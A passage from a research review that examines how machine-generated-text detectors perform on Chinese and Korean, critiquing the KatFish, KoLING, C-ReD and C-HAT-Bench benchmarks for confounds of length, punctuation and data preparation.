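Su and colleagues conclude that dense punctuation makes the detector more likely to flag a text. But their figures are counts per text, and the flagged machine abstracts had more than twice as many sentences as the unflagged human ones. The two groups used almost the same number of commas per sentence. The researchers' prompt asked for 300 to 400 words, so the higher counts may mostly reflect the requested length. Commas per 100 characters would be a fairer measure, but Su and colleagues don't report the text lengths needed to calculate it.

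Enumeration commas show that punctuation counts can be misleading. The flagged machine abstracts had more of them per text than the human abstracts (4.3 against 3.4), but the human abstracts had nearly twice as many per sentence (0.74 against 0.40). The equal comma rates are also consistent with the weak score (0.590) of SentenceSegment, the shared-task rule that treats long chains of clauses as a sign of human writing.

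The difference in how much sentence length varies looks more substantial. The detector was right about most texts, so the average standard deviations for all human and all machine abstracts must be close to 33 and 18. But standard deviations tend to be larger when sentences are longer, so without the average sentence length we can't tell whether the models' sentences varied less in proportion to their length.

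Data preparation may also have contributed. The human abstracts averaged about one more sentence than full stops, while the difference in the machine abstracts was 0.3 or less. Abstracts seldom contain question marks or exclamation marks, so many of the human files probably ended in a fragment with no full stop. Su and colleagues had noticed that many CNKI abstracts ended with details such as the degree-awarding institution. If some of these details remained, the program would have counted them as extra sentences, making the human sentence lengths look more uneven.

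Su and colleagues also retrained the detector on a larger mixture of texts, leaving out one statistic at a time. Leaving out the standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 94.1%. Leaving out any one of the four punctuation counts lowered it by less than 0.8 points. But leaving out all six statistics gave 94.3%, slightly better than leaving out the standard deviation alone. Differences of a few tenths of a point may therefore be chance variation between training runs, and they can't show which punctuation mark matters most.

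The six statistics don't include dashes or quotation marks. They also count Chinese and Western full stops together, which hides any difference between full-width and half-width forms. Such differences would be especially hard to interpret. For example, if a cleaning script converted half-width commas to full-width ones in only the human half of a dataset, a detector could separate the halves by comma width without learning anything about authorship.

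### KatFishNet's comma features

Korean has an alphabet and puts spaces between words, so its punctuation statistics don't apply to Chinese. Korean is still useful here because researchers have measured the same comma cues before and after controlling for length and punctuation.

*KatFishNet* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector of the same name and a dataset called KatFish. The dataset contains 470 human texts and 1,624 machine texts by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1. The texts are school essays, poems and abstracts of computing papers.

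Korean needs fewer commas than English. "But it rained, and we stayed at home" can be written 그러나 비가 왔고 우리는 집에 있었다, with no commas. The verb ending -고 means "and", and Korean spelling guidelines say it is natural to omit the comma after words such as 그러나 ("but"). A writer who follows English habits might write 그러나, 비가 왔고, 우리는 집에 있었다.

The models used more commas than people in all three kinds of text, and the difference was especially clear after connective endings such as -고:

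| Texts | Sentences with a comma, human | Sentences with a comma, machine | Connective endings followed by a comma, human | Connective endings followed by a comma, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 26.3% | 61.0% | 4.1% | 19.8% |
| Poems | 27.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| Abstracts | 47.5% | 65.2% | 13.3% | 28.0% |

Park and colleagues suggest that the models picked up these commas from English, which dominates their training text. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by comparing models trained on different amounts of English.

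KatFishNet turns comma use into five features:

1. the share of sentences with at least one comma;
2. the number of commas divided by the number of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words;
3. the average position of commas in the sentence, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end;
4. the average length of the segments between commas;
5. the variety of parts of speech on either side of the commas.

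Several of these features may largely repeat the first. In essays, the average comma position was 0.09 for people and 0.18 for models, and Park and colleagues conclude that models place commas later. But 0.09 is so close to the start of a sentence that sentences without commas were probably counted as zero. If so, dividing each average by the share of sentences with a comma gives about 0.34 for people and 0.30 for models, which reverses the difference. Counting those sentences as zero would also explain how people could use fewer commas and yet have shorter segments between them (4.35 against 8.56 for models).

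Park and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 80% of the human texts and the texts by GPT-4o. They tested it on the remaining human texts and the texts by the other three models. The last column gives the best result among the existing methods they tried.

| Texts | Solar | Qwen2-72B | Llama 3.1 | Average AUROC | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
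| Essays | 0.976 | 0.946 | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.813 |
| Poems | 0.627 | 0.935 | 0.632 | 0.731 | 0.660 |
| Abstracts | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.704 | 0.756 | 0.573 |

KatFishNet's comma features did much better on all three kinds of text than its other features, which measure spacing and grammatical variety. Describing the comma habits to a language model was far less effective. When Park and colleagues gave the Korean model Exaone 3.5 this description, its AUROC on essays was 0.488, slightly worse than guessing.

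Several features of the data make the essay result hard to interpret. Pupils in primary or middle school wrote 147 of the 181 human essays. The researchers asked the models to write like pupils of the same level, but the models may have punctuated like adults. The difference in commas was much smaller in the abstracts, which adults wrote. The human essays were also shorter, averaging 152 space-separated units compared with 268 for GPT-4o's. A fifth of the human texts is only about 36 essays, 38 poems and 20 abstracts.

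### How KoLING controlled length and punctuation

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, argue that KatFish made detection look easier than it is, since a classifier using only comma cues did well on it. In their test on KatFish, KatFishNet with only its comma features had an AUROC of 0.956 on essays, 0.721 on poems and 0.740 on abstracts.

Their own benchmark, KoLING, contains 50,902 test and training examples from student essays, abstracts of computing papers and newspaper editorials. The machine versions came from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Solar Pro 3, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small. Kim and Lee tried to remove differences in length and punctuation in three steps:

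1. They gave each model the material that the human author had, such as the essay question and reading passage, the body of the paper, or the editorial's title. They also asked for a text as long as the human one.
2. They adjusted the distribution of punctuation marks to match the corresponding human texts.
3. They randomly left out texts until each class had a similar distribution of lengths, at the cost of making the classes unequal in size.

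KoLING also has refined texts, which the models proofread, polished or paraphrased, and tests these separately from the generated ones. Kim and Lee trained the detectors on texts by Claude and tested them on texts by all five models.

They compared KatFishNet with their own detector, KoLingProbe:

| Texts | Generated, KatFishNet | Generated, KoLingProbe | Refined, KatFishNet | Refined, KoLingProbe |
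|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.737 | 0.912 | 0.609 | 0.851 |
| Abstracts | 0.531 | 0.740 | 0.500 | 0.669 |
| Editorials | 0.919 | 0.996 | 0.529 | 0.701 |
| Average | 0.729 | 0.883 | 0.546 | 0.740 |

Commas were almost useless for detecting refined texts. On refined abstracts, KatFishNet scored exactly 0.500 for each of the five models, the same result it would get by giving every text the same score. A model that only proofreads a text leaves most of the author's sentences intact, and Kim and Lee found that detection generally got easier with heavier rewriting.

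Commas still separated human-written from machine-generated editorials after Kim and Lee had adjusted the punctuation. KatFishNet scored a surprising 0.919, perhaps because the adjustment changed the number of punctuation marks more than their positions. It scored at least 0.86 for each of the five models, so the result did not depend on any single model.

The average of 0.729 is also weak evidence of how much the controls themselves lowered KatFishNet's score, because KoLING differs from KatFish in its models, human writers and kinds of text. A second experiment gives better evidence. Kim and Lee selected human and machine test texts from KatFish with similar lengths and numbers of commas, without changing any text.

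| Detector | Essays, before and after | Poems, before and after | Abstracts, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KatFishNet | 0.956, 0.813 | 0.721, 0.568 | 0.740, 0.649 | 0.806, 0.677 |
| Binoculars | 0.964, 0.938 | 0.631, 0.547 | 0.686, 0.680 | 0.760, 0.722 |
| KoLingProbe | 0.981, 0.937 | 0.793, 0.746 | 0.748, 0.664 | 0.841, 0.782 |

KatFishNet's score fell by about 0.13 on average, roughly twice as much as KoLingProbe's. It still scored 0.813 on essays, perhaps because the same number of commas can be spread over different numbers of sentences.

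The matched samples in this experiment are small because few human and machine essays in KatFish are similar in both length and comma use, so Kim and Lee treat the results as a trend. Matching also selects unusual texts, such as human essays with many commas and machine essays with few. Because the researchers matched length and comma use together, the results can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

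### KoLingProbe's 47 features

KoLingProbe uses evidence from five levels of language:

| Level | Number of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phonology | 12 | Misspellings such as 성공율 for 성공률 ("success rate") |
| Morphology | 11 | Spaces before certain nouns and auxiliary verbs |
| Syntax | 9 | KatFishNet's five comma features and the variation in sentence length |
| Semantics | 9 | How often a noun and verb occur together in Korean Wikipedia |
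| Pragmatics | 6 | The mix of formal and informal sentence endings |

A separate logistic regression gives a probability for each level, and another combines the five probabilities. Morphology on its own did best, with an average AUROC of 0.778 over generated and refined texts. Syntax, which includes the commas, reached 0.611.

KoLingProbe beat the 14 other methods in Kim and Lee's main comparison, but its averages obscure weak results on some texts. The averages include texts by Claude, whose writing the method had seen in training. On generated abstracts, it scored 0.899 for Claude but only 0.63 to 0.65 for GPT-4o, Qwen and Mistral. That test had only 79 abstracts, so these figures are rough.

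The detector's features could also reflect how the data were prepared. Kim and Lee controlled length and punctuation but not spacing, and five of the morphological features involve spacing or closely related patterns. Korean writers have some choice about where to put spaces, and newspapers may apply a house style. Newspaper editing could therefore explain part of the near-perfect score of 0.996 on editorials.

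Spelling and spacing are easy to change as well. When Kim and Lee added typing errors to the machine essays only, KoLingProbe's AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.755 at an error rate of 5% and to 0.688 at 10%. A fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual supervised detector, did better than KoLingProbe on essays without added errors but fell almost to chance once the error rate passed 3%.

### Commas at the ends of lines in Korean poems

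In KatFishNet's original results, the comma features scored 0.935 on poems by Qwen2-72B but only about 0.63 on those by Solar and Llama. Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, found the reason. They calculated the share of lines ending in a comma in each poem and averaged it over 189 poems from each source:

| Source | Lines ending in a comma |
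|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 37.6% |
| People | 3.3% |
| Gemini-3 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% |

Qwen puts commas between clauses, as in prose, and then breaks the line there. In one five-line poem about stars, three lines end in a comma, including 하늘을 가득 채우며, ("filling the sky,"). Line-ending commas alone separated Qwen's poems from human ones with an AUROC of 0.969. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 ended slightly fewer lines with commas than people did, so a rule based on Qwen would tend to classify their poems as human. KatFishNet's comma features scored 0.588 on GPT-5.2 and 0.595 on Gemini-3.

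In poems, a comma at the end of a line is evidence of Qwen2-72B, not of machine writing in general. Averaging several models can hide this. The 2025 figures, which combined four models, showed more commas in machine-written poems than in human ones, but much of the usable signal came from one model.

The poetry researchers built another detector that ignores punctuation. It uses the poem's length, the variety of its line endings, the share of lines ending in a connective, the variation in line length and the share of characters that are spaces. Its average AUROC over seven models was 0.836, compared with 0.706 for KatFishNet's comma features alone and 0.758 for KatFishNet's comma and spacing features together.

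GPT-5.2 used an unusually high share of spaces, and that feature alone gave an AUROC of 0.961 on its poems but 0.489 on Solar's. Features that help a detector recognise one model can make it worse at recognising another. When the researchers added KatFishNet's comma and spacing features to their detector, the score for Qwen rose from 0.798 to 0.920, but the score for GPT-5.2 fell from 0.964 to 0.800 and the average fell slightly.

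### Arguments for and against normalisation

The case for normalisation is that a detector should not score higher for recognising where a file came from. If schoolchildren wrote the human texts, or a website changed the punctuation, a detector can score well on the benchmark and fail elsewhere. KatFishNet scored lower on the matched KatFish texts, which shows that its high score depended partly on length and comma counts.

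The argument against adjusting punctuation in a benchmark is that some of these differences come from how the models write. Qwen's commas at the ends of lines are one example. Commas after Korean connective endings are probably another, since the difference appeared in essays, poems and abstracts. Someone checking an unedited chatbot answer would have this evidence, so a benchmark that removes it may underestimate how well a detector could do. Adjusting the punctuation in a machine text also produces a text that no model wrote.

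Some ways of normalising punctuation remove more evidence of authorship than others. Converting all commas to the same character keeps their number and position. Adjusting the number of commas to match human texts removes differences caused by how the texts were collected, but also any difference in how often the model and people use commas. Even converting characters may remove some evidence, for example if a model tends to use half-width marks after English words and people don't.

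In the KoLING editorials, comma patterns distinguished the human texts from those of all five models. The difference could come from a habit the models share or a house style the newspapers share. Either would produce a high score that falls when the commas are removed, so comparing scores before and after normalisation can't show which explanation is right.

### An experiment on Chinese

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary authorship and preparation independently. An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that copy-editing removes one comma per 100 characters, and that models use one more than people do:

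| Commas per 100 characters | Unedited | Copy-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Machine | 6.0 | 5.0 |

A dataset of published books and raw chatbot answers would show a difference of 2.0, twice the real one, while one of unedited blog posts and copy-edited machine articles would show no difference. Only a comparison within one column gives the true difference of 1.0.

An experiment on Chinese could work as follows:

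1. Ask people to write essays, reviews and stories in the same supervised text editor, without help from a language model. Ask several current models for texts on the same topics and of the same lengths, and save their output unchanged.
2. Make several versions of every text, human and machine. One stays as it was, one goes through a web form, one goes through a script that standardises full-width and half-width marks, and one goes to a copy editor who doesn't know who wrote it.
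3. Train a detector that sees only punctuation on human and machine texts with the same preparation. Test it on new writers and new models.
4. Train a second detector on copy-edited human texts and unedited machine texts. Test it with the preparation reversed.

If the first detector works, punctuation says something about who wrote a text, because preparation can't explain the result. Testing each model separately would show whether the punctuation habit is common to models or specific to one, as in the Korean poems. If the second detector does well on texts prepared like its training data but fails when the preparation is reversed, it has learned to detect how the texts were prepared.

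Researchers could also use the same texts to measure how much normalisation reduces a detector's accuracy. They could give the first detector texts with standardised characters, then with standardised line breaks as well, and finally with matched comma rates. Since the human and machine texts would have been prepared in the same way from the start, any consistent loss of accuracy would mean that normalisation had removed real differences between people's writing and models' output.

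## How well do detectors developed on English work on Chinese?

The answer depends on which parts of a detector come from English. It is easy to confuse three cases:

- An English-trained classifier runs on Chinese unchanged. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, for example, learned to tell human-written web pages from the output of GPT-2.
- A general zero-shot method, such as Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, runs with a scoring model that handles Chinese well. Only the scoring model and the threshold need to change.
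- A classifier learns from labelled Chinese texts. Its design may be the same as an English detector's, but its cues come from Chinese.

Two benchmarks from 2026, C-ReD and C-HAT-Bench, provide most of the evidence on classifiers. They provide less evidence on Chinese-capable scoring models, because Qing and colleagues used only English-centred ones and Yang and colleagues don't name theirs. The best evidence on Chinese-capable scoring models comes from the 2025 shared task, where Binoculars with two Qwen models was almost perfect on unaltered stories.

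### Public detectors on C-ReD

*C-ReD* contains 12,997 human texts and 115,613 machine texts. The human texts are news reports from 2005 to 2011, answers from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, film reviews from the site Douban, model essays for the national college entrance exam, and abstracts and introductions of academic papers. A separate set contains news in traditional characters. The machine texts come from nine models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Doubao 1.5 Pro.

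The prompts imitate real requests. For an essay, the model received the title and instructions in the style of the exam. For an abstract, it received the paper's title and keywords.

Qing and colleagues first ran public detectors without any training on C-ReD. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine generators.

| Detector | Film reviews | Essays | Answers | News | Academic | News, traditional characters |
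|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa, smaller | 0.646 | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.494 | 0.432 | 0.479 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa, larger | 0.612 | 0.539 | 0.526 | 0.370 | 0.406 | 0.584 |
| RADAR | 0.829 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.464 | 0.517 | 0.534 |
| ImBD | 0.876 | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.806 | 0.762 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.973 | 0.873 | 0.976 | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-J | 0.700 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
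| LAPD with Llama 2 | 0.886 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.941 | 0.915 | 0.932 |

OpenAI's detectors did about as well as guessing, or worse, on everything except film reviews. RADAR, a classifier trained against a program that paraphrases machine text to evade it, was useful on reviews and answers but not on news or academic writing.

ReMoDetect did much better, although neither benchmark's description of it mentions Chinese training texts. It is built on a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Chatbots learn to produce answers that such models score highly, and this tendency may carry over between languages better than the peculiarities of GPT-2's English. LAPD, a zero-shot method that looks for statistical traces of the same preference training, also did well when using an English-centred scoring model.

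Qing and colleagues' view that English methods can't be applied directly to Chinese therefore holds for OpenAI's detectors, but not for ReMoDetect or LAPD.

### Training on Chinese

The researchers then trained OpenAI's two detectors and ImBD on Chinese texts. ImBD uses a version of GPT-J tuned to prefer machine-like writing and compares a text's tokens with that model's predictions. The training texts came from seven of the nine generators, leaving out Claude and Gemini. For traditional characters, the researchers trained on a separate set of news. These are the averages afterwards, again over all nine generators:

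| Detector after training | Film reviews | Essays | Answers | News | Academic | News, traditional characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa, smaller | 0.997 | 0.912 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa, larger | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.969 | 0.994 |
| ImBD | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.983 |

The improvement carried over to Claude and Gemini, the two generators missing from training. Averaged over the five main kinds of writing, the larger OpenAI detector scored 0.990 on Claude and 0.970 on Gemini, compared with 0.981 on the seven generators used in training.

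This is a narrow test of transfer, because the sources of the human texts and the prompts stayed the same. Some prompts also asked for a different kind of text from the human text they were paired with. In one published example, a Douban user describes seeing *Your Name* after a roommate's exams and finding it less moving than expected. The prompt given to GPT-4o for the same film asked for a viewing guide covering the intended audience and cultural background, so a detector could separate the two texts by genre.

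Length may also have helped the detectors on film reviews. The human reviews average 125 characters, DeepSeek-V3's 179 and Doubao's 135. If the lengths in each group follow a normal distribution with the published averages and spreads, length alone would give an AUROC of about 0.98 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.67 for Doubao. The almost perfect scores on film reviews are therefore weak evidence that the detectors learned how models write.

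Transfer to another kind of writing was much less reliable. Qing and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of writing by one generator and tested them on all five kinds. On GPT-4o texts, the smaller OpenAI detector trained on film reviews scored 1.000 on film reviews but only 0.583 on news. When trained on news, it scored 0.989 on news and 0.984 on film reviews.

However, training on news did not work well for every generator. When the texts came from Qwen2.5, the same detector scored only 0.642 on essays after training on news. Some differences may also come from unstable training. After training on academic texts by Qwen2.5, the larger detector scored 0.744 on academic texts, while the smaller one scored 0.980.

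Qing and colleagues also trained the three detectors only on C-ReD's answers and tested them on Chinese questions and answers from M4, a separate multilingual dataset with machine answers by ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, davinci-003. Each test had 600 pairs of human and machine texts.

| Detector | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after | davinci-003, before | davinci-003, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
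| OpenAI RoBERTa, smaller | 0.606 | 0.817 | 0.635 | 0.647 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa, larger | 0.568 | 0.889 | 0.399 | 0.745 |
| ImBD | 0.975 | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.982 |

Qing and colleagues call this strong transfer. The larger detector's improvement fits that description, but the smaller detector's results on davinci-003 barely improved. ImBD was already accurate before training on C-ReD, so its high scores are little evidence of the new data's value.

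The detectors did well on traditional characters after training on news written in them, but the researchers don't report how a detector trained only on simplified characters would do on such news.

Training a detector on Chinese doesn't guarantee that it will work on new Chinese texts either. Jin and colleagues' Chinese RoBERTa did not work well when applied to stories in the 2025 shared task.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 was difficult

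DeepSeek-R1 works through a problem in writing before it gives its final answer. Before training on C-ReD, most detectors did worse on its texts than on those of other models, and the gap was largest for essays:

| Detector | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood with GPT-J | 0.233 | 0.878 | 0.991 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-J | 0.379 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| LAPD with Llama 2 | 0.683 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
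| ImBD, before training | 0.567 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| ImBD, after training | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Larger OpenAI detector, after training | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.979 |

An AUROC of 0.233 means that the human essay was more predictable to GPT-J than R1's in about 77% of pairs. The human essays alone can't explain this, because the same essays were easy to separate from GPT-4o's. R1's wording must have been unusually hard for GPT-J to predict.

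Qing and colleagues attribute this to R1's reasoning, which they think makes its writing more coherent and human-like. They didn't test R1 with its reasoning turned off, and R1 also differs from V3 in its training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

They also conclude that such traits fundamentally limit how reliable detection can be. ImBD's results fit this view, since R1 remained the hardest generator for it to detect on four of the five kinds of writing after training. But ImBD still depends on how predictable a text is. The larger OpenAI detector doesn't, and it scored 0.989 on R1's news and 0.981 on R1's academic writing, both above the detector's averages for all nine generators. R1's texts were hard for methods based on predictability, but they contained other cues that a trained classifier could use.

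### Language models as judges

Qing and colleagues also asked eight language models to label texts as human or machine. They gave each model a plain instruction, one with three pairs of human and machine texts, or one with Qwen3's description of the differences. With the plain instruction, GPT-4o labelled almost everything human, including its own writing. The table shows the shares of human texts and of its own texts that GPT-4o labelled correctly.

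| Texts | Plain instruction: human, machine | With examples: human, machine | With description: human, machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100%, 0% | 99.8%, 90.0% | 99.7%, 81.1% |
| Essays | 100%, 0% | 79.3%, 97.7% | 87.3%, 41.3% |
| Answers | 98.9%, 0% | 91.6%, 99.6% | 93.7%, 97.5% |
| News | 99.6%, 0% | 93.1%, 98.9% | 97.3%, 15.8% |
| Academic | 99.0%, 1.0% | 88.0%, 96.5% | 82.5%, 55.5% |

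Other models had the opposite bias. Given the plain instruction, Qwen2.5 labelled 97.5% of the human academic texts as machine-generated.

Examples helped most models far more than the description did, but they didn't make every model safe to use as a judge. Even with examples, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about a fifth of the human essays. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most dependable judge. With examples, it wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of human texts in any test and caught 80% to 99% of machine texts.

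Achieving these results requires labelled examples of the same kind of writing, which a teacher with one suspicious essay may not have. The models used as judges are also older than the leading models of late 2026, and newer ones might do better with a plain instruction.

### Seventeen detectors on C-HAT-Bench

*C-HAT-Bench* tests newer generators, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, and writing that people and models share. Its 5,000 human texts come in equal numbers from news, court documents, Zhihu answers, Chinese Wikipedia and modern literature. Yang and colleagues had six models turn them into 240,539 variants of four types:

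- **Continuation (28,321 texts):** the model keeps the first 30 tokens of the human text and writes the rest.
- **Filling (36,907):** the model replaces either 15–35% or 50–75% of the characters, in a single block at the end or in several separate passages.
- **Rewriting (59,038):** the model either polishes individual sentences or reorganises the text more freely while keeping its facts.
- **Writing from a brief (116,273):** the model receives only a topic and a length, or also the main facts, a detailed outline, or an outline with a sample text by a person.

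The continuations serve as the reference, and Yang and colleagues call the other three types collaborative. The table gives AUROC scores for some of the 17 detectors, averaged over the variants of each type.

| Detector | Continuation | Filling | Rewriting | From a brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 0.480 | 0.402 | 0.562 | 0.487 |
| RADAR | 0.540 | 0.347 | 0.449 | 0.421 |
| ChatGPT Detector, Chinese version | 0.724 | 0.627 | 0.673 | 0.714 |
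| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.725 | 0.640 | 0.555 | 0.635 |
| Longformer | 0.826 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.713 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.833 | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.836 |
| Binoculars | 0.874 | 0.664 | 0.637 | 0.792 |
| SpecDetect | 0.895 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.868 |
| BLOOMZ-3B classifier | 0.979 | 0.785 | 0.651 | 0.831 |

A classifier built on BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, scored highest on continuations, at 0.979. Yang and colleagues describe its training texts as a mixture of human and machine writing but don't name the languages, so we can't tell from its score how well an English-trained classifier works on Chinese.

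SpecDetect, a zero-shot method, scored 0.895. It treats the log-probabilities of successive tokens as a signal, like a sound wave, and measures the signal's total energy. It was the best detector on both filled and rewritten texts.

The ChatGPT Detector was trained on the Chinese half of HC3, the collection of ChatGPT answers from early 2023. Longformer was trained on MAGE, a mainly English collection with texts from 27 models. Longformer scored higher on continuations, so a detector trained on varied English texts can do better on Chinese than one trained on old Chinese texts from a single chatbot. On filled and rewritten texts, however, the ChatGPT Detector did better, and Longformer was barely better than guessing.

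### When people and models share the writing

Averaged over all 17 detectors, AUROC was 0.734 on continuations and 0.646 on the collaborative texts, which is 12.0% lower. This percentage understates the loss because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The detectors' average margin over guessing fell by more than a third, from 0.234 to 0.146.

RADAR had the largest relative fall, 44.4%, from 0.540 on continuations to 0.300 on texts where a model had replaced 50–75% of the characters in separate passages. But RADAR was already close to guessing on continuations. At 0.300, it ranked the human text as more machine-like in 70% of pairs, so its output was more informative than before, but in the wrong direction. The BLOOMZ classifier had a smaller fall, 35.2%, but went from an excellent score of 0.979 to a poor 0.634 on freely rewritten texts.

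Detection depends on how much of a text a model wrote and where its passages are. Binoculars scored 0.770 when a model had written the last 50–75% of a text, 0.673 when a similar share was in separate passages, and 0.579 when only 15–35% was, also in separate passages. A detector that scores the whole text averages human and machine passages, so a small machine contribution has little effect on the result.

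More detailed instructions also made machine texts harder to detect. The BLOOMZ classifier scored 0.998 when the generators were given only a topic and a length, and 0.786 when they were also given the main facts. Adding an outline lowered the score slightly, to 0.771, and adding a human-written sample text made almost no difference.

The effect is clearer at a fixed false positive rate. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, the BLOOMZ classifier was 98.2% accurate on texts written from a topic alone and 52.7% accurate on texts whose last 15–35% was machine-written. If the test had equal numbers of human and machine texts, the classifier caught about 97% of the machine texts written from a topic and 6% of those with a machine-written ending. At a 5% false positive rate, SpecDetect caught about 32% of the texts with a machine-written ending.

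Some misses on rewritten texts wouldn't matter to a school that lets students use a model to polish their sentences.

Yang and colleagues also trained two detectors to find where filled texts switch between human and machine writing. One labels each token as human or machine, and the other scores each sentence and looks for abrupt changes in the scores. On texts with a short machine-written ending, the token-based detector found no boundary in 70.9% of cases, and the sentence-based one predicted an average of 4.5 boundaries where there was only one. Even with an error of one sentence allowed, their overall F1 scores for matching boundaries were 0.287 and 0.277.

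### Uneven transfer

Yang and colleagues trained AIGC-detector-zhv2, a detector based on a Chinese RoBERTa, on one type of text at a time to test how well it transferred to other types. When trained on filled texts, it also worked well on continuations and on texts written from a brief, but when trained on either of those, it did poorly on filled texts.

A plausible reason is that a detector trained on filled texts must learn to recognise machine-written passages among human ones, and this also helps it detect wholly generated texts, which consist of such passages. A detector trained on wholly generated texts can rely on features of the whole text, which become weaker when some passages are human-written. ImBD showed a smaller imbalance in the same direction.

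Subject matter had a similar effect. After training on news, AIGC-detector-zhv2 averaged 87.5% accuracy on the other kinds of writing. After training on Zhihu answers, it averaged 79.9%, with only 61.8% on court documents. When trained on other kinds of writing, it did worst on literature, averaging 78.2%, but training on literature gave 85.4% on the rest. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the labelled test texts to choose each threshold.

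Which generator's texts were best for training depended on the detector. Texts by GPT-5.5 were the most useful for AIGC-detector-zhv2 and the least useful for ImBD, so a developer can't assume that training texts that suit one detector will suit another.

### Cues that both benchmarks remove

Neither benchmark measures how much formatting, such as a double line break or a bulleted list, would help detectors identify an answer pasted directly from a chatbot. Qing and colleagues removed Markdown, headings and bullet points, and merged each text into a single paragraph. Yang and colleagues removed Markdown, web-page code and extra spaces.

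Qing and colleagues also restored missing punctuation in the human answers and film reviews. This makes the texts easier to compare, but it hides casual writers' habit of leaving out punctuation, which might have distinguished them from models.

Cleaning didn't remove every trace of the source. A human news report that Yang and colleagues print in full begins with its headline and the label 新浪体育讯 ("Sina Sports news"), with no punctuation separating them from the opening sentence. The version that GPT-5.5 or another model wrote from only the topic begins with an ordinary sentence. If many of the news texts look like this, a detector trained on them could learn to recognise Sina's page layout.

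### The same detectors on English

Low scores on Chinese don't prove that the language is the problem, because old detectors also fail on recent English. *MAGA-Bench* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) pairs 72,000 human-written English texts with texts that 12 generators wrote from the titles. The closest condition in C-HAT-Bench is writing from a given topic and length. The last column averages results across the five main kinds of writing in C-ReD.

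| Detector | English, from titles | Chinese, from topics (C-HAT-Bench) | Chinese, C-ReD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa, smaller | 0.569 | 0.482 (size not stated) | 0.521 |
| RADAR | 0.634 | 0.583 | 0.641 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.840 | 0.727 | 0.788 |
| Binoculars | 0.868 | 0.867 | not tested |

OpenAI's detector was only slightly better than guessing on English, but Song and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.985 for it on answers from HC3. Much of its failure on recent Chinese texts may therefore come from the newer generators and kinds of writing. RADAR's average on C-ReD and Binoculars' score on C-HAT-Bench were each about the same as that detector's score on English. Only Fast-DetectGPT did clearly worse on both Chinese benchmarks than on English.

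These comparisons are rough because the generators, genres and text lengths differ, and the zero-shot methods may have used different scoring models. Equal scores could hide a disadvantage in Chinese if the Chinese texts happened to be easier to classify. A fair comparison of zero-shot methods would also need scoring models that predict the two languages equally well, and none of these benchmarks includes one.

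For trained classifiers, *DetectRL-X* is a better basis for comparison, because its English and Chinese texts cover the same genres and come from the same four generators. Wu and colleagues found that supervised detectors lose more accuracy than statistical ones on unfamiliar languages, but this finding covers several languages together and doesn't show how much an English-trained classifier loses on Chinese.

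The fall on collaborative texts may not be unique to Chinese. When Song and colleagues changed the prompts and generation process to make English machine texts more human-like, the average AUROC of 12 detectors fell from 0.714 to 0.633. This relative fall of 11.4% is close to the 12.0% in C-HAT-Bench, although a machine wrote the English texts in full. *WETBench* (2025), which covers Wikipedia writing tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, found that detectors were least accurate when a model had rewritten the style of an existing text. Nobody appears to have repeated C-HAT-Bench's filling tasks in English, so it remains unknown whether a machine-written ending is harder to detect in Chinese than in English.

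## Why do detectors serve many languages poorly?

Detectors do badly in many languages partly because labelled texts are scarce. Chinese now has several large detection benchmarks, but most languages have none. In addition, a threshold chosen on one language often fails on another, many text-analysis programs are designed for English, and some texts labelled as human may be machine translations. Grammar and script seem to matter less. With enough training texts, a multilingual classifier can separate human from machine writing about as well in Arabic or Chinese as in English.

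### Few labelled texts

*CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) compared ten detectors on news articles and social media posts in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. Eight language models produced the machine versions. For the social media texts, the models paraphrased human posts, so a three-class scheme would count these versions as refined text.

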